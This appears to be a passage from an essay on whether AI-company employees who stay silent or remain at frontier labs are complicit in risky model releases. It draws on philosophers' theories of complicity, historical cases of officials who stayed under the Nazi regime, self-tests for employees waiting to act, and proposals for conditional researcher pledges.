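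Coxon's case is also weak evidence about whether safety staff should stay. He and Zarkesh both trained new models, so neither departure removed anyone from safety work. If Anthropic replaced Coxon with someone less worried, it lost a concerned employee but no safety research. A pretraining researcher who uses the retention argument has to rely on their influence over colleagues and executives, because the work itself brings more powerful models closer.

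### What turnover figures can show

Kokotajlo estimated in 2024 that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on the safety of highly capable AI and that around 16 remained, according to The Decoder. Transformer counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left by May of that year. OpenAI had reportedly fired two of them over alleged leaks.

These are rough counts for one company in one year, and Kokotajlo, a critic of the company, based his on what he knew. To interpret them, we would also need to know how many people leave OpenAI in an ordinary year, how many of the 14 it replaced, and whether its models became less safe as a result. Kokotajlo said the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". Leaving one at a time may have been the least effective way to leave, because OpenAI lost much of its safety staff without having to respond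 to a joint demand.

The publicised cases are a poor sample of everyone who left. Alberto observes that news coverage focuses on people who move from one AI company to another and tends to miss those who leave the industry. Most of the people Shlegeris knew who had left hadn't publicly criticised their employers, so they would not appear in the table above either.

The effect of people who stay is even harder to measure. A researcher who prevents a bad release by persuading a manager to repeat a test usually can't tell anyone outside the company. That success doesn't make the news, and neither does someone staying for five years and changing nothing. Companies could supply some of the missing evidence by publishing how often their safety teams recommended a delay and how often executives agreed.

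## What makes a silent or remaining employee complicit

An employee can rarely tell whether staying made a company's models safer, but may still wonder whether they share the blame for what the company does. Suppose the company releases the model with the broken safeguard, and criminals use it to shut down a hospital's computers. The evaluator who said nothing about the failed test did not attack the hospital or approve the release. Whether the evaluator is complicit depends on what complicity is, which philosophers dispute.

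### What counts as complicity

A person is complicit if they are morally responsible for contributing to a wrong committed mainly by someone else. The usual example is a getaway driver, who helps others rob a bank. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Chiara Lepora, of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin define complicity as a "causal (or potentially causal)" secondary contribution to another person's wrong.

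People who commit a wrong together are more than complicit. Lepora and Goodin call them co-principals, and each bears full responsibility. For example, two executives who agree to hide the test result and ship the model are co-principals.

Associating with a wrongdoer falls short of complicity. According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a set of notes on their book, a person can tacitly assent to a wrong, forgive it, keep company with the wrongdoer or be nearby without contributing. Having lunch with the executives every week does not make an employee complicit in the release. But keeping company can become a contribution, as Luban notes, if it makes the wrongdoers think that others approve. If the executives conclude from those lunches that the safety team is content, and ship the model more readily, the employee has helped them.

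Failing to prevent harm is different again. A programmer at another company who hears a rumour about the safeguard and ignores it may have neglected a duty to help, but had no part in the release. The German philosopher Karl Jaspers argued after the Second World War that such a person can still carry a "metaphysical" guilt, which comes from living close to evil and doing nothing. He distinguished this from moral guilt because he thought nobody had a duty to sacrifice their life in a useless protest.

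The evaluator's silence is hard to place. It looks like a failure to prevent harm, but reporting failed tests is the evaluator's job.

### Whether taking part is enough

Under the philosopher Christopher Kutz's Complicity Principle, anyone who intentionally participates in a group's wrongdoing is accountable for what the group does, "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in Pauer-Studer, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, 2018). In his book *Complicity* (2000), Kutz rejects the common assumption that people are accountable only for harm they could control and made a difference to.

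Kutz's best-known example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many airmen took part that the city would have burned even if any one of them had not flown. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog post that puts the dead at 35,000 civilians, explains that each airman still has a moral connection to the firestorm that somebody at home in Iowa lacks. An airman who dismissed his part because his own plane made no difference would be overlooking that connection. He should feel regret, be honest about what he did and perhaps work for peace, which is a milder response than punishment.

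Kutz explains the connection through participatory intentions, which are intentions to do one's part in something people do together. Two friends have them when one buys wine and the other buys cheese for a shared picnic. Employees also intend to do their part at work, even when they dislike the result. Kutz imagines an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe some of them end up in land mines. The engineer doubts the company's aims but keeps working with it, and Kutz considers that enough to make him accountable. He also imagines Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings whose university laboratory takes money from the US Defense Department for technology the military will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project.

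Pauer-Studer thinks this reply depends too much on psychology. Kutz says Miriam could not sincerely keep up her story, but some people deceive themselves without any discomfort. Pauer-Studer asks instead whether the person's account of their job is coherent, given the organisation's rules and aims. An evaluator might say, "My job is to stop unsafe models from shipping." That account is coherent at a company that holds releases when tests fail, but not at one that ships regardless, because the evaluator doesn't have that job there, even if they sincerely believe they do.

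It is also unclear whether Kutz's principle covers an employee who hopes the release will fail but keeps preparing it. Lawson (2013) extends the principle so that people are blameworthy for a collective harm if they knowingly participate in it. Under this version, employees are not excused because they never wanted the bad outcome, which nearly everyone at a company can say. But the extended principle also covers a great many people, including both the receptionist who has read about the failed test in a newspaper and the chief scientist who designed the model. Both knowingly take part, and it would be absurd to blame them equally.

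### How much blame

Lepora and Goodin are more useful here because they ask how blameworthy a person is. Their answer depends on four factors.

- **Badness.** How serious is the main wrong?
- **Responsibility.** Did the person act voluntarily, and did they know what they were contributing to?
- **Contribution.** How much did they add? A contribution counts for more if it is close to the wrong and hard to reverse, or if the person helped plan the wrong.
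- **Shared purpose.** How far did they want what the wrongdoer wanted?

The second factor allows for excuses. Aragon and Jaggar (2018), in *Agency, complicity, and the responsibility to resist structural injustice*, list the usual ones as coercion, force, illness, madness and ignorance that is not the person's fault. An employee whose visa depends on the job is under more pressure than one with a year's savings, but neither faces the kind of threat that would remove all responsibility. Ignorance excuses an engineer who could not have known about the failed test, but not one who didn't know because they had stopped opening the safety team's emails.

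Someone can contribute a lot to wrongdoing without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose. *What is complicity?*, another note on the book, gives the example of a researcher whose improved facial recognition algorithm contributes to later harm by others. She is less to blame because she did not join them, but her work still made the harm possible.

### How silence can be a contribution

These accounts do not easily explain how someone can be complicit by saying nothing. In *Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence*, Jenna Donohue describes Benedict, a board member who knows that his corporation is doing something seriously wrong and never mentions it to the board, a regulator or the press. Most people would call him complicit even if he did not cause the wrong or intend to support it, and even if speaking up would have changed nothing.

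Donohue explains this by saying that we have duties concerning how other people reason about what to do. For example, we shouldn't lie to them, and we should take reasonable care that our conduct doesn't leave them with false beliefs. A person who fails in such a duty in connection with a wrong that someone else then commits is complicit in that wrong. As a director, Benedict had a duty to tell his fellow directors why the corporation should stop.

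Actions can express approval too. *A Deliberative Conception of Moral Complicity* (Donohue, 2021) describes a getaway driver who tells the robber that robbery is wrong but drives him to the bank anyway. By driving, she acts as though the robbery were permissible, and so tells him that it is. An evaluator who mentions a doubt at lunch and then signs the test report without comment does something similar.

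Donohue considers the objection that Benedict is responsible for his own silence but not for what the corporation did. The objection has some force when the wrongdoer already knows everything the silent person could say. It has less force in the evaluator's case, because the executives may believe the safeguard works partly because nobody has told them otherwise. Donohue leaves open what people must say and to whom, so her theory doesn't determine whether a memo to a manager is enough. Since the evaluator's duty concerns what the decision-makers believe, a clear report that reaches them would probably fulfil most of it.

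On her account, a person becomes complicit only when the other person goes ahead, so the evaluator has six weeks to avoid complicity in this release. Objecting to the next model nine months from now, however bravely, would not undo complicity in this one.

### Davis's complicity theory of whistleblowing

If contributing to a wrong is bad in itself, employees may have a reason to speak out even when it will not prevent any harm. Davis (1996) built a theory on this idea in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*. Roughly, he holds that employees have a duty to go public if they belong to the organisation voluntarily, learned the facts through their work, and believe, correctly and with justification, that the organisation is doing serious moral wrong and that their own work will contribute to it unless they speak out.

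Davis argued that theories such as De George's, which start from the harm to the public, do not fit the facts about whistleblowers well. A duty to prevent harm seems strongest when preventing it takes little sacrifice, but whistleblowers often sacrifice a great deal. Many reveal wrongs that do not physically hurt anyone, such as cheating on a contract. Whistleblowers also often fail to prevent the harm they report.

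He tested his theory on Roger Boisjoly's testimony to the commission that investigated the *Challenger* disaster. Boisjoly could not save the crew by testifying, because they were already dead. On a complicity theory he still had a strong reason to testify, because Thiokol employed him and had used his work on the seals. If the company had given the commission a misleading account and he had kept quiet, he would have been part of the deception.

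The two approaches can disagree about who at the evaluator's company must speak out. Suppose a lawyer there learns about the failed safeguard by accident and has as much evidence as the evaluator. If going public would stop the release, both have the same reason to do it under a harm-based theory. Under Davis's theory, only the evaluator has a duty to do it, unless the lawyer's own work also contributes to the release. If going public would achieve nothing, De George would not require either of them to speak, but Davis might still require the evaluator to.

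Critics reply that Davis misunderstood the harm-based theories and misread some of the cases. A more basic worry is that his theory seems to put keeping the employee free of wrongdoing ahead of protecting the hospital's patients. An employee could satisfy it by resigning before doing any work on the release, without warning anybody. The theory is more convincing as an explanation of why an insider who helped create a danger has a stronger duty to warn people about it than an outsider who merely noticed it.

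### Arendt's claim that obedience is support

Employees who stay often say that they obey outwardly but disagree inwardly. Hannah Arendt, who fled Germany in 1933, rejected this excuse from people who had kept their posts under Hitler. She wrote that obedience in politics is support. She thought the regime would have collapsed if all those who later called themselves opponents had stayed at home when the Nazis took over the country's organisations. They would not have needed to protest or risk a concentration camp.

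Luban adds a second reason why obedience might count as support. When something alarming happens, people check whether others are alarmed, and they are partly reassured if everyone keeps working. An employee who privately objects but keeps coming to work therefore makes it harder for colleagues to trust their own doubts.

Arendt claimed that people should always leave. He tested this claim on two lawyers who stayed in the German government under Hitler, reasoning that if officials could do real good even there, she could not be right. This report uses the cases only to test the argument for staying, not to suggest that AI companies resemble that regime.

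### Bernhard Lösener

Lösener joined the Nazi Party in 1930 and became the Interior Ministry's legal specialist on Jewish affairs. In September 1935 his superiors called him in to help draft the Nuremberg Laws. By his own account, the drafters gave Hitler four versions, Lösener argued for the mildest, and Hitler chose it.

Lösener spent the following years trying to limit how many people the laws covered. An earlier law had counted anyone with one Jewish grandparent as a Jew, and some in the party wanted one great-grandparent to be enough. He helped set the threshold at three grandparents in most cases. He claimed that this protected up to 100,000 people of mixed descent, and that he later persuaded Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, to exempt 20,000 Jews in mixed marriages from deportation to the death camps.

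But he also wrote the decrees that put the laws into effect, and a commentary on them. He checked that sterilising all "half-Jews" was technically impossible, then drafted a letter recommending it, which he defended as a way to save them from death. When he learned in December 1941 that German Jews had been murdered near Riga, he asked for a transfer, but stayed in the same job for the fifteen months until it came through. In 1944 he sheltered a fugitive wanted over the plot to kill Hitler and was arrested by the Gestapo.

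Most of this comes from Lösener's own memoir and testimony, and Luban distrusts his figures. They are counts of people on paper, and an official category did not guarantee anyone's safety. Himmler may have had other reasons for the exemption. Lösener was sure that a fanatic would have replaced him, although the superior who would have chosen the replacement was partly on his side. His memoir describes occasional battles over definitions during a ten-year career, but not what he did the rest of the time.

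### Helmuth James von Moltke

Moltke never joined the Nazi Party. From 1939 he advised the military's intelligence service on international law and tried to make the army obey it. In March 1940 he lost an argument, probably about shooting French prisoners, and insisted on having his dissent recorded. An admiral took the dissent to Hitler, who issued an order that adopted Moltke's conclusion. In September 1941 he helped stop a plan to send 500 Jewish hostages to their deaths for every German soldier killed.

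He often failed, or succeeded only briefly. In November 1941 he opposed a decree against Jews at a meeting where the other 24 men supported it. He halted it, but the government issued it later that month. He could not stop Hitler's order to shoot captured commandos. Once he delayed the conscription of forced labourers by ten days, and took comfort in having given hundreds of thousands of people ten more days of normal life.

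Moltke also secretly organised a group that planned a democratic Germany after Hitler. He worried that he was guilty merely for drinking tea in a heated flat while knowing what was happening in the east. But contrary to Arendt, he concluded that decent people had a duty to keep crime within bounds, and he never resigned. The regime executed him in January 1945.

### Why Luban judges them differently

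Luban applies Lepora and Goodin's four factors to both men. Neither man has an excuse under the first two, because the wrongs around them were terrible and both stayed knowingly and voluntarily. They differ on the other two, contribution and purpose. Luban finds that Moltke put all his professional effort into preventing war crimes and contributed nothing to them, whereas Lösener helped write the laws. Moltke also shared none of the regime's aims, while Lösener had joined the party out of conviction and wanted a society in which Jews lived in peace as second-class subjects.

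Lösener probably saved more people, so somebody who counts only lives might rank him higher. Luban accepts that this is possible but thinks it leaves out too much, including honesty, courage and each man's daily work. He concludes that Arendt was wrong to rule out staying, though he excuses only people who actually resist while they stay. He also thinks her answer is too easy, because a regime collapses only if nearly everyone goes home, and very few people will.

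Luban may be too generous in finding that Moltke contributed nothing. Moltke worked in military intelligence, which he knew helped Germany fight the war. It would be safer to say that he made a small contribution to the war and spent his career opposing its crimes. Luban's two cases show that staying can be justified, but because he chose remarkable men, they don't show how many officials stayed with similar hopes and prevented nothing.

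Arendt's argument is weaker for a company than for a state. Losing a few hundred engineers might cripple one laboratory, but a rival could continue the work. The excuse that leaving was impossible is also weaker, because an engineer who leaves an AI company usually risks losing money rather than persecution by the Gestapo.

### "Someone else would have done it"

The Nazis would have passed the Nuremberg Laws without Lösener, and probably in a harsher form. Luban replies that it would still be "insane to deny causation", because Lösener wrote the clauses.

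Suppose ten equally skilled engineers build a dangerous feature. Each can truthfully say that the other nine would have built it without them. If that removed responsibility, nobody would be responsible for the feature. Under Kutz's principle, each engineer is responsible because they took part, even though the group didn't need them.

Replaceability does matter to the separate question of whether to leave, and people who judge acts only by their results will say that nothing else counts. The philosopher Bernard Williams answered them in 1973 with the story of George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. George is offered a job researching them, and if he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it. If only results count, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning ignored the special responsibility each of us has for what we ourselves do. Even someone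 who thinks George should take the job can admit that he would then be making weapons.

The defence that anyone else would have done the same is even weaker for silence. An evaluator who uses it is making a self-serving guess about a colleague's character, since a braver colleague in the same post might have reported the test.

### "I stayed to reduce the harm"

This is a better defence because it gives a reason for taking part. It also lowers a person's blame under the fourth factor, since someone who wants less harm does not share the wrongdoer's purpose. Luban accepts that Lösener mainly wanted to soften the laws. But Lösener also helped write them, and Luban says his good and bad contributions "don't cancel each other out".

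The harm an employee allows by staying silent isn't cancelled by the harm they later prevent, because the two affect different people. Suppose an evaluator stays silent about a flawed safeguard in the current model to keep influence, then uses that influence to fix a flaw in the next model that would have exposed five hospitals. Meanwhile, attackers use the current model against one hospital. Four fewer hospitals suffer overall, so the evaluator may have made the right choice. The patients at the one hospital still have a complaint, because they never agreed to that exchange. A surgeon who cuts a patient open to remove a tumour is in a different position, because the patient who is harmed also benefits and agreed to the operation.

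Lepora and Goodin conclude that the right act can still be morally bad in some respect. Luban, borrowing a phrase from Williams, calls what is left over a "moral remainder". An employee might therefore need to admit what happened, apologise and help repair the damage. A person who would do the same again but accepts that they owe those patients an explanation has understood this better than one who points to the four hospitals and considers the matter closed.

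Many people who stay can reduce harm without contributing to it. An evaluator who reports every failed test and refuses to sign misleading reports, for example, does little harm that their good work would need to outweigh. Complicity is harder to judge when employees contribute to harm to gain influence, such as by approving a weak safeguard this month to win a stronger one next year.

### Three people at the laboratory

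In this example, the safeguard is broken and releasing the model in this state would be wrong. The evaluator has told nobody. An engineer has spent the year making the model better at writing code, which also makes it better at writing attacks. An executive signs the release.

| Factor | Evaluator | Engineer | Executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badness of the wrong | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Responsibility | High, because they know the result and could report it | Depends on what they have heard, or avoided hearing | High if they saw the result, lower if nobody told them and they had asked |
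| Contribution | Withholds the warning, which they can correct until release day | Makes an attack more damaging, and cannot easily take the work back | Makes the decision |
| Shared purpose | None in an unsafe release, though they may want their shares to vest | Wants a capable model, not its misuse | Wants the release |

The executive is the author of the release, not an accomplice to it. If criminals then attack the hospital, they are the attack's authors, and the executive may be complicit in it. The criminals' guilt does not reduce the executive's responsibility for giving them the tool without a working safeguard, although executives sometimes blame misuse entirely on the people who misuse a product.

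The engineer probably contributed most to the size of the danger but knew least about the broken safeguard. If they had good reason to think it worked, they deserve little blame. Once they hear about the failed test, however, carrying on as before would make them accountable under Kutz's principle, even if their next improvement never helps an attacker. They could reduce their share of the responsibility by asking the release team about the result or by declining to work on that release.

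The evaluator's complicity depends most on whether they report the problem or stay silent. Staying silent also lowers the executive's responsibility, because an executive who asked and heard nothing has a partial excuse. If the evaluator files a report and the executive reads it and signs anyway, the evaluator has contributed almost nothing to the decision, and the executive can no longer claim not to have known.

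The evaluator could still become complicit after reporting the failure. Suppose the company announces that its safety team tested the model thoroughly, but doesn't mention the failure. People believe the announcement partly because the evaluator works there. The evaluator would need to ask for a correction. If the company refused, they would be helping to mislead people if they continued to lend their name to such statements.

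### Complicity in a risk

All of this assumed that the release was wrong, but the evaluator doesn't know whether anyone will be hurt. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that criminals will carry out a serious attack that a working safeguard would have stopped. If complicity requires an actual attack, the silent evaluator has a 95 per cent chance of not being complicit. Complicity would then depend on luck, and this standard would give the evaluator no guidance before the release, when they have to decide whether to object.

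It makes more sense to treat the release itself as the wrong. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still endangered everyone on the road, and the friend who handed over the keys helped. Likewise, if releasing the model exposes people to a danger the company has no right to impose, the wrong is complete on release day, whether or not an attack follows. If the hospital is attacked, the company and its helpers, who were already at fault, also owe the victims compensation.

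Lepora and Goodin's phrase "potentially causal" covers help that might have contributed to a wrong but turned out not to matter, such as a coding improvement that no attacker uses. It doesn't address uncertainty about whether the release was wrong.

Imposing a risk on people is not always wrong, since every useful technology endangers somebody. A company that tests carefully, fixes the problems it finds and is honest about the ones that remain may be entitled to release a model that someone later misuses. If so, an employee who helped is not complicit, even if an attack happens. The company acted wrongly if taking the risk was unreasonable, given the evidence it had or could easily have obtained.

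The evaluator may be complicit even if the safeguard works. The failed test gave them reason to doubt it, and repeating the test would have taken only three days. Shipping without that check would be reckless, whatever the check would have shown. The evaluator kept the result to themselves, so nobody ran it. Davis's theory has trouble with this case because it requires the employee's belief about the wrong to be true. If the wrong is the failure to check, that belief can still be true when the safeguard is sound.

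The same reasoning applies to the largest disagreements about AI, but it cannot settle them. Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic even though he thought technology like the company's could destroy humanity's future. Kutz would say that Carlsmith is taking part. Whether he is taking part in a wrong depends on whether anybody may take such a risk, and on whether the world is safer if careful companies build this technology than if they leave it to others. Two employees can agree about what complicity is and still disagree about whether either of them is complicit, because one thinks the project is a reasonable risk and the other does not.

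## Tests for when waiting has become complicity

An employee who claims to be waiting for the right moment may have a plan or an excuse, and may not be able to tell which. Ten tests can help to distinguish them. Luban drew three from the careers of Lösener and Moltke, and two come from Turner's criticism of people who held back during his campaign at Google. The other five are in neither man's work, but follow from the premises of the argument for waiting. An honest person could fail any one test and a self-deceiver could pass it, so several failures are stronger evidence of an excuse than one. Even a sincere plan concerns only the later decision, so the evaluator could pass most of the tests and still share the blame for the release in six weeks.

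### Luban's three conditions

Luban thinks people can justify staying in such a post only if they continually try to do some good or prevent some particular harm. The evaluator passes this test if they can name something they did in the past month, such as getting a misleading sentence removed from a safety report, and fails if they can name only things they intend to do. The test would be unfair to someone who has had nothing to object to for a month because the project is in a quiet phase. It is too easy on people who win many small improvements to a project that should not go ahead at all. Lösener fought over legal definitions for years, and said there was a limit beyond which more resistance would "spoil the whole thing".

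The employee must also keep their judgement while they wait. Luban suspects that both lawyers kept theirs by continuing to act, because people who speak out have to rehearse their arguments and would be embarrassed to back down later. If he is right, months of silence can change what an employee believes as well as delay what they do. The evaluator could check for this by writing down today what failure rate would be unacceptable, then answering again in six months. They pass if the answer is the same or they can name the evidence that changed it. A reviewer who saw only the two numbers might wrongly fail someone who changed their answer because the company had added good safeguards. The test would also pass someone who complains about the company in private but still signs whatever it wants, because their opinions haven't changed.

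*Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* rejects this approach, arguing that people who join a frontier company expecting to influence it are deluded and should quit. If corruption were certain, nobody could trust an employee's own answers to these tests. Luban found that neither lawyer's moral commitments eroded in office, although he thinks Lösener deceived himself about other things, including how seriously he had taken Hitler's racist speeches. These cases show that corruption isn't certain, but both men were unusual, so it may still be the usual result. An employee should therefore have somebody else check the answers.

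The last condition is room to act, which Luban calls *Spielraum*, a German engineering term for the play between the parts of a machine. He knows a former government tax lawyer who had no room. The Reagan administration fired her as soon as she objected that it was illegal to give tax exemptions to universities that discriminated by race. Room depends on having allies, or at least silent sympathisers, and Luban thinks it is time to leave when there are none.

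The evaluator passes if two colleagues would back an objection and managers have changed something after an objection in the past year. They fail if no objection has changed anything and nobody would join the next one. A new employee may fail only because they have had no time to make allies. Moltke created much of his own room to act by speaking up when outnumbered. A popular employee may pass without ever asking their allies for anything.

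Luban also gives as a reason to resign that it could inspire others. He saw no sign that either lawyer's resignation would have done so, but Coxon's encouraged staff at several companies. An employee can therefore be wrong to stay even if they are not deceiving themselves about waiting.

### Turner's two tests

Turner distinguishes between help that requires a sacrifice and help that doesn't. A simple test is whether an employee still gives the second kind, for example by answering colleagues' questions truthfully, pointing them to the right person or mentioning a test result to the team that needs it. An employee who always finds a reason not to do these things fails, because saving political capital can't explain refusing help that requires no sacrifice.

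Helping may be riskier than it looks to the person asking. Someone planning an anonymous disclosure, for example, has to avoid visible sympathy with the cause, because it would narrow the list of suspects. Turner accepted that nobody owed support to his particular plan, but he expected to see some kind of action, and he took the lack of visible results as evidence that people hadn't tried. That inference is hard on people who tried in private and failed. An employee who does small favours for every dissenter and feels brave, but never objects to anything, would also wrongly pass the test.

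His other test applies to people who have made a public pledge. If their employer then does something the pledge seems to forbid, Turner thinks they have three honest options: explain publicly how staying fits the pledge, say that they no longer hold it and why, or leave. They fail the test if they keep their name on the pledge and say nothing. He argues that this silence makes the next promise worth less, because employers and governments learn that signers won't act on their pledges.

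Jeff Dean would have failed this test for about three months in 2026, when he stayed at Google without explanation after it signed the Pentagon contract. Turner later credited him with honouring his pledge by leaving, although Dean's reasons aren't public. If he spent those months arranging to leave over the contract, failing him would have been unfair. Someone deceiving themselves could pass by publishing a clever explanation and interpreting their pledge so narrowly that it forbids nothing. The test also doesn't apply to people who never made a pledge, so employers shouldn't treat never having failed it as a sign of principle.

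### Five more tests

The argument for waiting depends on assumptions, including that the employee will recognise the later decision and act on it. An employee can state these assumptions in a form that another person could check.

| Test | Passing | Failing | Who might fail unfairly | Who might pass while deceiving themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A written trigger | "If the new model's safeguard fails a test, I will write to the board within a week" | "If things get really bad" | Someone who acts promptly on a danger they hadn't foreseen | Someone who picks an event that will almost certainly never happen |
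| A date | "By the end of month six, whatever has happened" | "When the time is right" | Someone whose company keeps the date of the decision secret | Someone who picks a date when it will be too late to change anything |
| A person outside the company who knows | A friend has a copy and will ring on the date | Nobody knows, or only colleagues who are also waiting | Someone whose only close friends are colleagues | Someone who chooses an admirer who will accept any excuse |
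| A record of what they did meanwhile | Dated reports, questions and refusals | Nothing, or only private reflections | Someone who persuades people in conversation and writes little down | Someone who drafts strong memos and sends none |
| A limit on their own contribution | "I will test this model, but I won't sign a report that leaves out a failure" | Doing whatever keeps them trusted | A junior employee who can't choose tasks | Someone who gives up one task they disliked and does all the others |

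A written trigger is useful because people easily excuse whatever is happening at the time. Turner makes the same point about company principles, which he thinks work only if leaders commit to them before they know what they would gain by breaking them. Joe Carlsmith's warning sign at Anthropic would be finding that he no longer writes as freely as he wants. This is something like a trigger, but only he can tell when it has happened. Publishing nothing critical of the company for a year would be a cruder trigger, but his readers could check it.

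The date is there in case the trigger never occurs. For example, the company might cancel the new model's safeguard tests, and then no test could fail.

A limit on contribution matters because the employee keeps working while they wait. In the earlier illustrative model, waiting averted 3.6 units of harm on average. If an engineer's own work over the same nine months added four units of harm that nobody else would have added, they would have caused more harm than they averted by waiting.

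### When the plan has to stay secret

Employees who plan to resist can object that these tests expose them. If the company learns that the evaluator intends to fight the next deployment, it can move them to another team long before the meeting. Employees who plan to resist therefore have to look loyal, and outsiders can't distinguish them from employees who are loyal.

Moltke had this problem. Fritz Reck, a conservative who kept a secret anti-Nazi diary, counted him among the men who had given the regime cover for years and turned on it only to gain an alibi. Luban thinks this was unfair, because Reck almost certainly didn't know about Moltke's efforts to prevent atrocities. Secrecy also made Moltke less effective. One of his memoranda reached President Roosevelt, but Supreme Court Justice Felix Frankfurter mistakenly advised that it was a decoy.

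But people can easily claim afterwards that they resisted in secret. Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's first chancellor, joked that more people seemed to have joined the 1944 plot against Hitler than had been living in Germany at the time. Moltke's resistance, by contrast, is documented in the letters he regularly wrote to his wife during the war about what he had argued, whom he had persuaded and where he had lost.

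The evaluator can do something similar without telling the company, by leaving a dated copy of the plan with a lawyer. The evaluator could also publish a digital fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from the document. The code doesn't reveal the contents, but it lets anyone check later that the text is unchanged. A dishonest person could prepare three different plans this way and produce whichever looked best, so the lawyer should know how many there are. If the evaluator tells a friend who isn't a lawyer, the friend needs only the trigger and the date, not the test results or anything else confidential.

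Employees who keep a plan to resist secret can still speak up about the facts. Moltke risked execution and still told rooms full of officers that they were wrong. An evaluator can report a failed test as part of the job without telling anyone at work what they will do if the company ignores the next failure. Someone who says that even the test result must stay secret is no longer protecting a plan to resist.

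### Making later action more likely

The tests show whether an employee has a plan, but someone with an excellent plan can still lose their nerve. A few arrangements make that less likely.

The first is to depend less on the company's shares. Savings that cover a year's expenses wouldn't replace the $600,000 of shares that the evaluator would lose by leaving early, but they would pay the rent. One Anthropic employee has made a legally binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity, which halves what they personally lose by leaving. The pledge doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because someone who wants a charity to have the money also wants the shares to vest. Waiting for the shares to vest before acting is a poor plan, because companies often grant more each year and there may always be some that haven't vested.

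Stating limits publicly also helps, because employees would be embarrassed to break them. An employee could announce two limits, a lower one at which they will reconsider their position and a higher one at which they will leave. They should word these limits with the company's likely response in mind. If someone promises to resign when a safeguard fails its test, the company can avoid the resignation by not running the test. It is harder to avoid if the employee promises to resign when the safeguard fails or if nobody has tested it by March.

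A friend who gains nothing from the answer can review the decision. Lösener wrote that his friends, and the persecuted people who came to him for help, persuaded him "over and over again" to stay in his post. The people he was helping had good reason to want him there, so their advice was weak evidence about whether he was right. Colleagues with shares in the same company also have a stake in the answer. The evaluator would do better to ask someone in another industry, and to describe the case as if it were a stranger's.

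Employees' forecasts of their own actions can also help. At the start of 2026 Turner registered a prediction about whether he would leave Google DeepMind that year. An evaluator who writes "90 per cent likely to object by month six" and then doesn't object has some reason to trust their next promise less.

### Conditional pledges

Many employees would object alongside others but not alone. When Coxon resigned, an Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that it was "what we've all been saying", according to The Irish Times. Moltke noticed that a surprising number of people take a stand once somebody else has, but added that "there always has to be one to go first". A conditional pledge removes the need for someone to go first, because each signer promises to act only if enough others promise too.

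Five evaluators might sign an objection to a release. Ana will sign if there are at least two signatures including hers, Ben and Chloe if there are three, Dev if there are four, and Eve only if there are six. Nobody would sign an open petition first, because even Ana needs a second name. If they all tell a trusted custodian their conditions in private, the custodian can look for the largest group in which everyone's condition holds. That group is Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, so the custodian publishes their names together and keeps Eve's secret.

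*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes such a pledge for the whole industry. Signers would stop advancing AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier laboratory signed. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The laboratories are tentatively OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A website would publish a running count of signers at each laboratory, labelled only "Org A", "Org B" and so on, and keep the names confidential until the condition was met. The proposal is modelled on a moratorium in biology, in which researchers agreed to stop work towards "mirror life" because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

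According to the proposal, the pledge would be useful even if it never took effect. A high count would show that many researchers are willing to give something up, which most open letters don't show, and a low count would show that governments can't leave the industry to regulate itself. But a company could just as easily cite a low count as proof that its staff aren't worried.

The first practical problem is verification. If anyone can sign, pranksters can inflate the count, and real employees may walk out and find that half of their supposed colleagues don't exist. Signers of "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter from nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI staff in early 2026, had to prove that they had a company email address, according to Clubic's *Des centaines d'ingénieurs chez Google et OpenAI s'unissent pour bloquer l'utilisation militaire*. A secret pledge can't safely copy this,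 because the employer runs the email system. By the proposal's own account, there is probably no risk-free way to confirm a work address. Small groups can do without email checks by having two existing members vouch for each newcomer in person, but this would be slow across seven companies and three continents.

Signatories could face retaliation even before the pledge takes effect, if a custodian leaks their names or a court demands them. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018) describes a partial solution, designed for victims who will report a crime only if others accuse the same person. Several organisations with independent interests hold the allegations jointly, and until enough of them match, nobody can reveal a name without the cooperation of at least a majority of those organisations. A university, a union and a law firm could hold a researchers' pledge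 in the same way. However, the system publishes the names once enough people have signed, and it does not protect them from retaliation after that.

Astral Codex Ten explains that US law protects "concerted activity" by two or more workers, even without a recognised union. A company may not fire people for planning demands together or for striking over working conditions. Workers lose this protection if they strike over a safety issue unrelated to the workplace, but many safety demands do concern the workplace, including how many people work on the safety team and whether AI will take over researchers' jobs.

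According to the same article, companies are likely to avoid firing dozens of researchers worth tens of millions of dollars each. That is less reassuring for an ordinary evaluator, or for anyone on an H-1B visa, who if fired would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. The proposal also notes that staff at Chinese companies might face consequences beyond losing their jobs.

Defection is harder to solve, because nobody can enforce the promise. If Dev withdraws, the other three evaluators still meet their conditions. If Ben withdraws too, Chloe drops out because only two signatures are left, and then Ana drops out because she is on her own, so the objection falls from three names to none. An industry-wide pledge could shrink in the same way. If organisers need 50 people to stop work and expect 70 per cent to keep their word, they would need to wait for about 72 signatures. But a higher number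 is harder to reach, and the company can use the published count to decide when to start offering bonuses.

Signers also need some way to withdraw, if only because people change jobs. A fair rule might give everyone two weeks' private notice before the pledge takes effect. Anyone could withdraw during that time, and the custodian would publish the remaining names only if there were still enough.

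Requiring every laboratory to take part makes success unlikely. If each of the seven had an independent 60 per cent chance of reaching its number, the chance that all seven would do so is less than 3 per cent, and the chance that at least five would is 42 per cent. But the companies left out would keep working. One commenter on the proposal estimated that the laboratories they trusted least were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would also need some staff from those laboratories.

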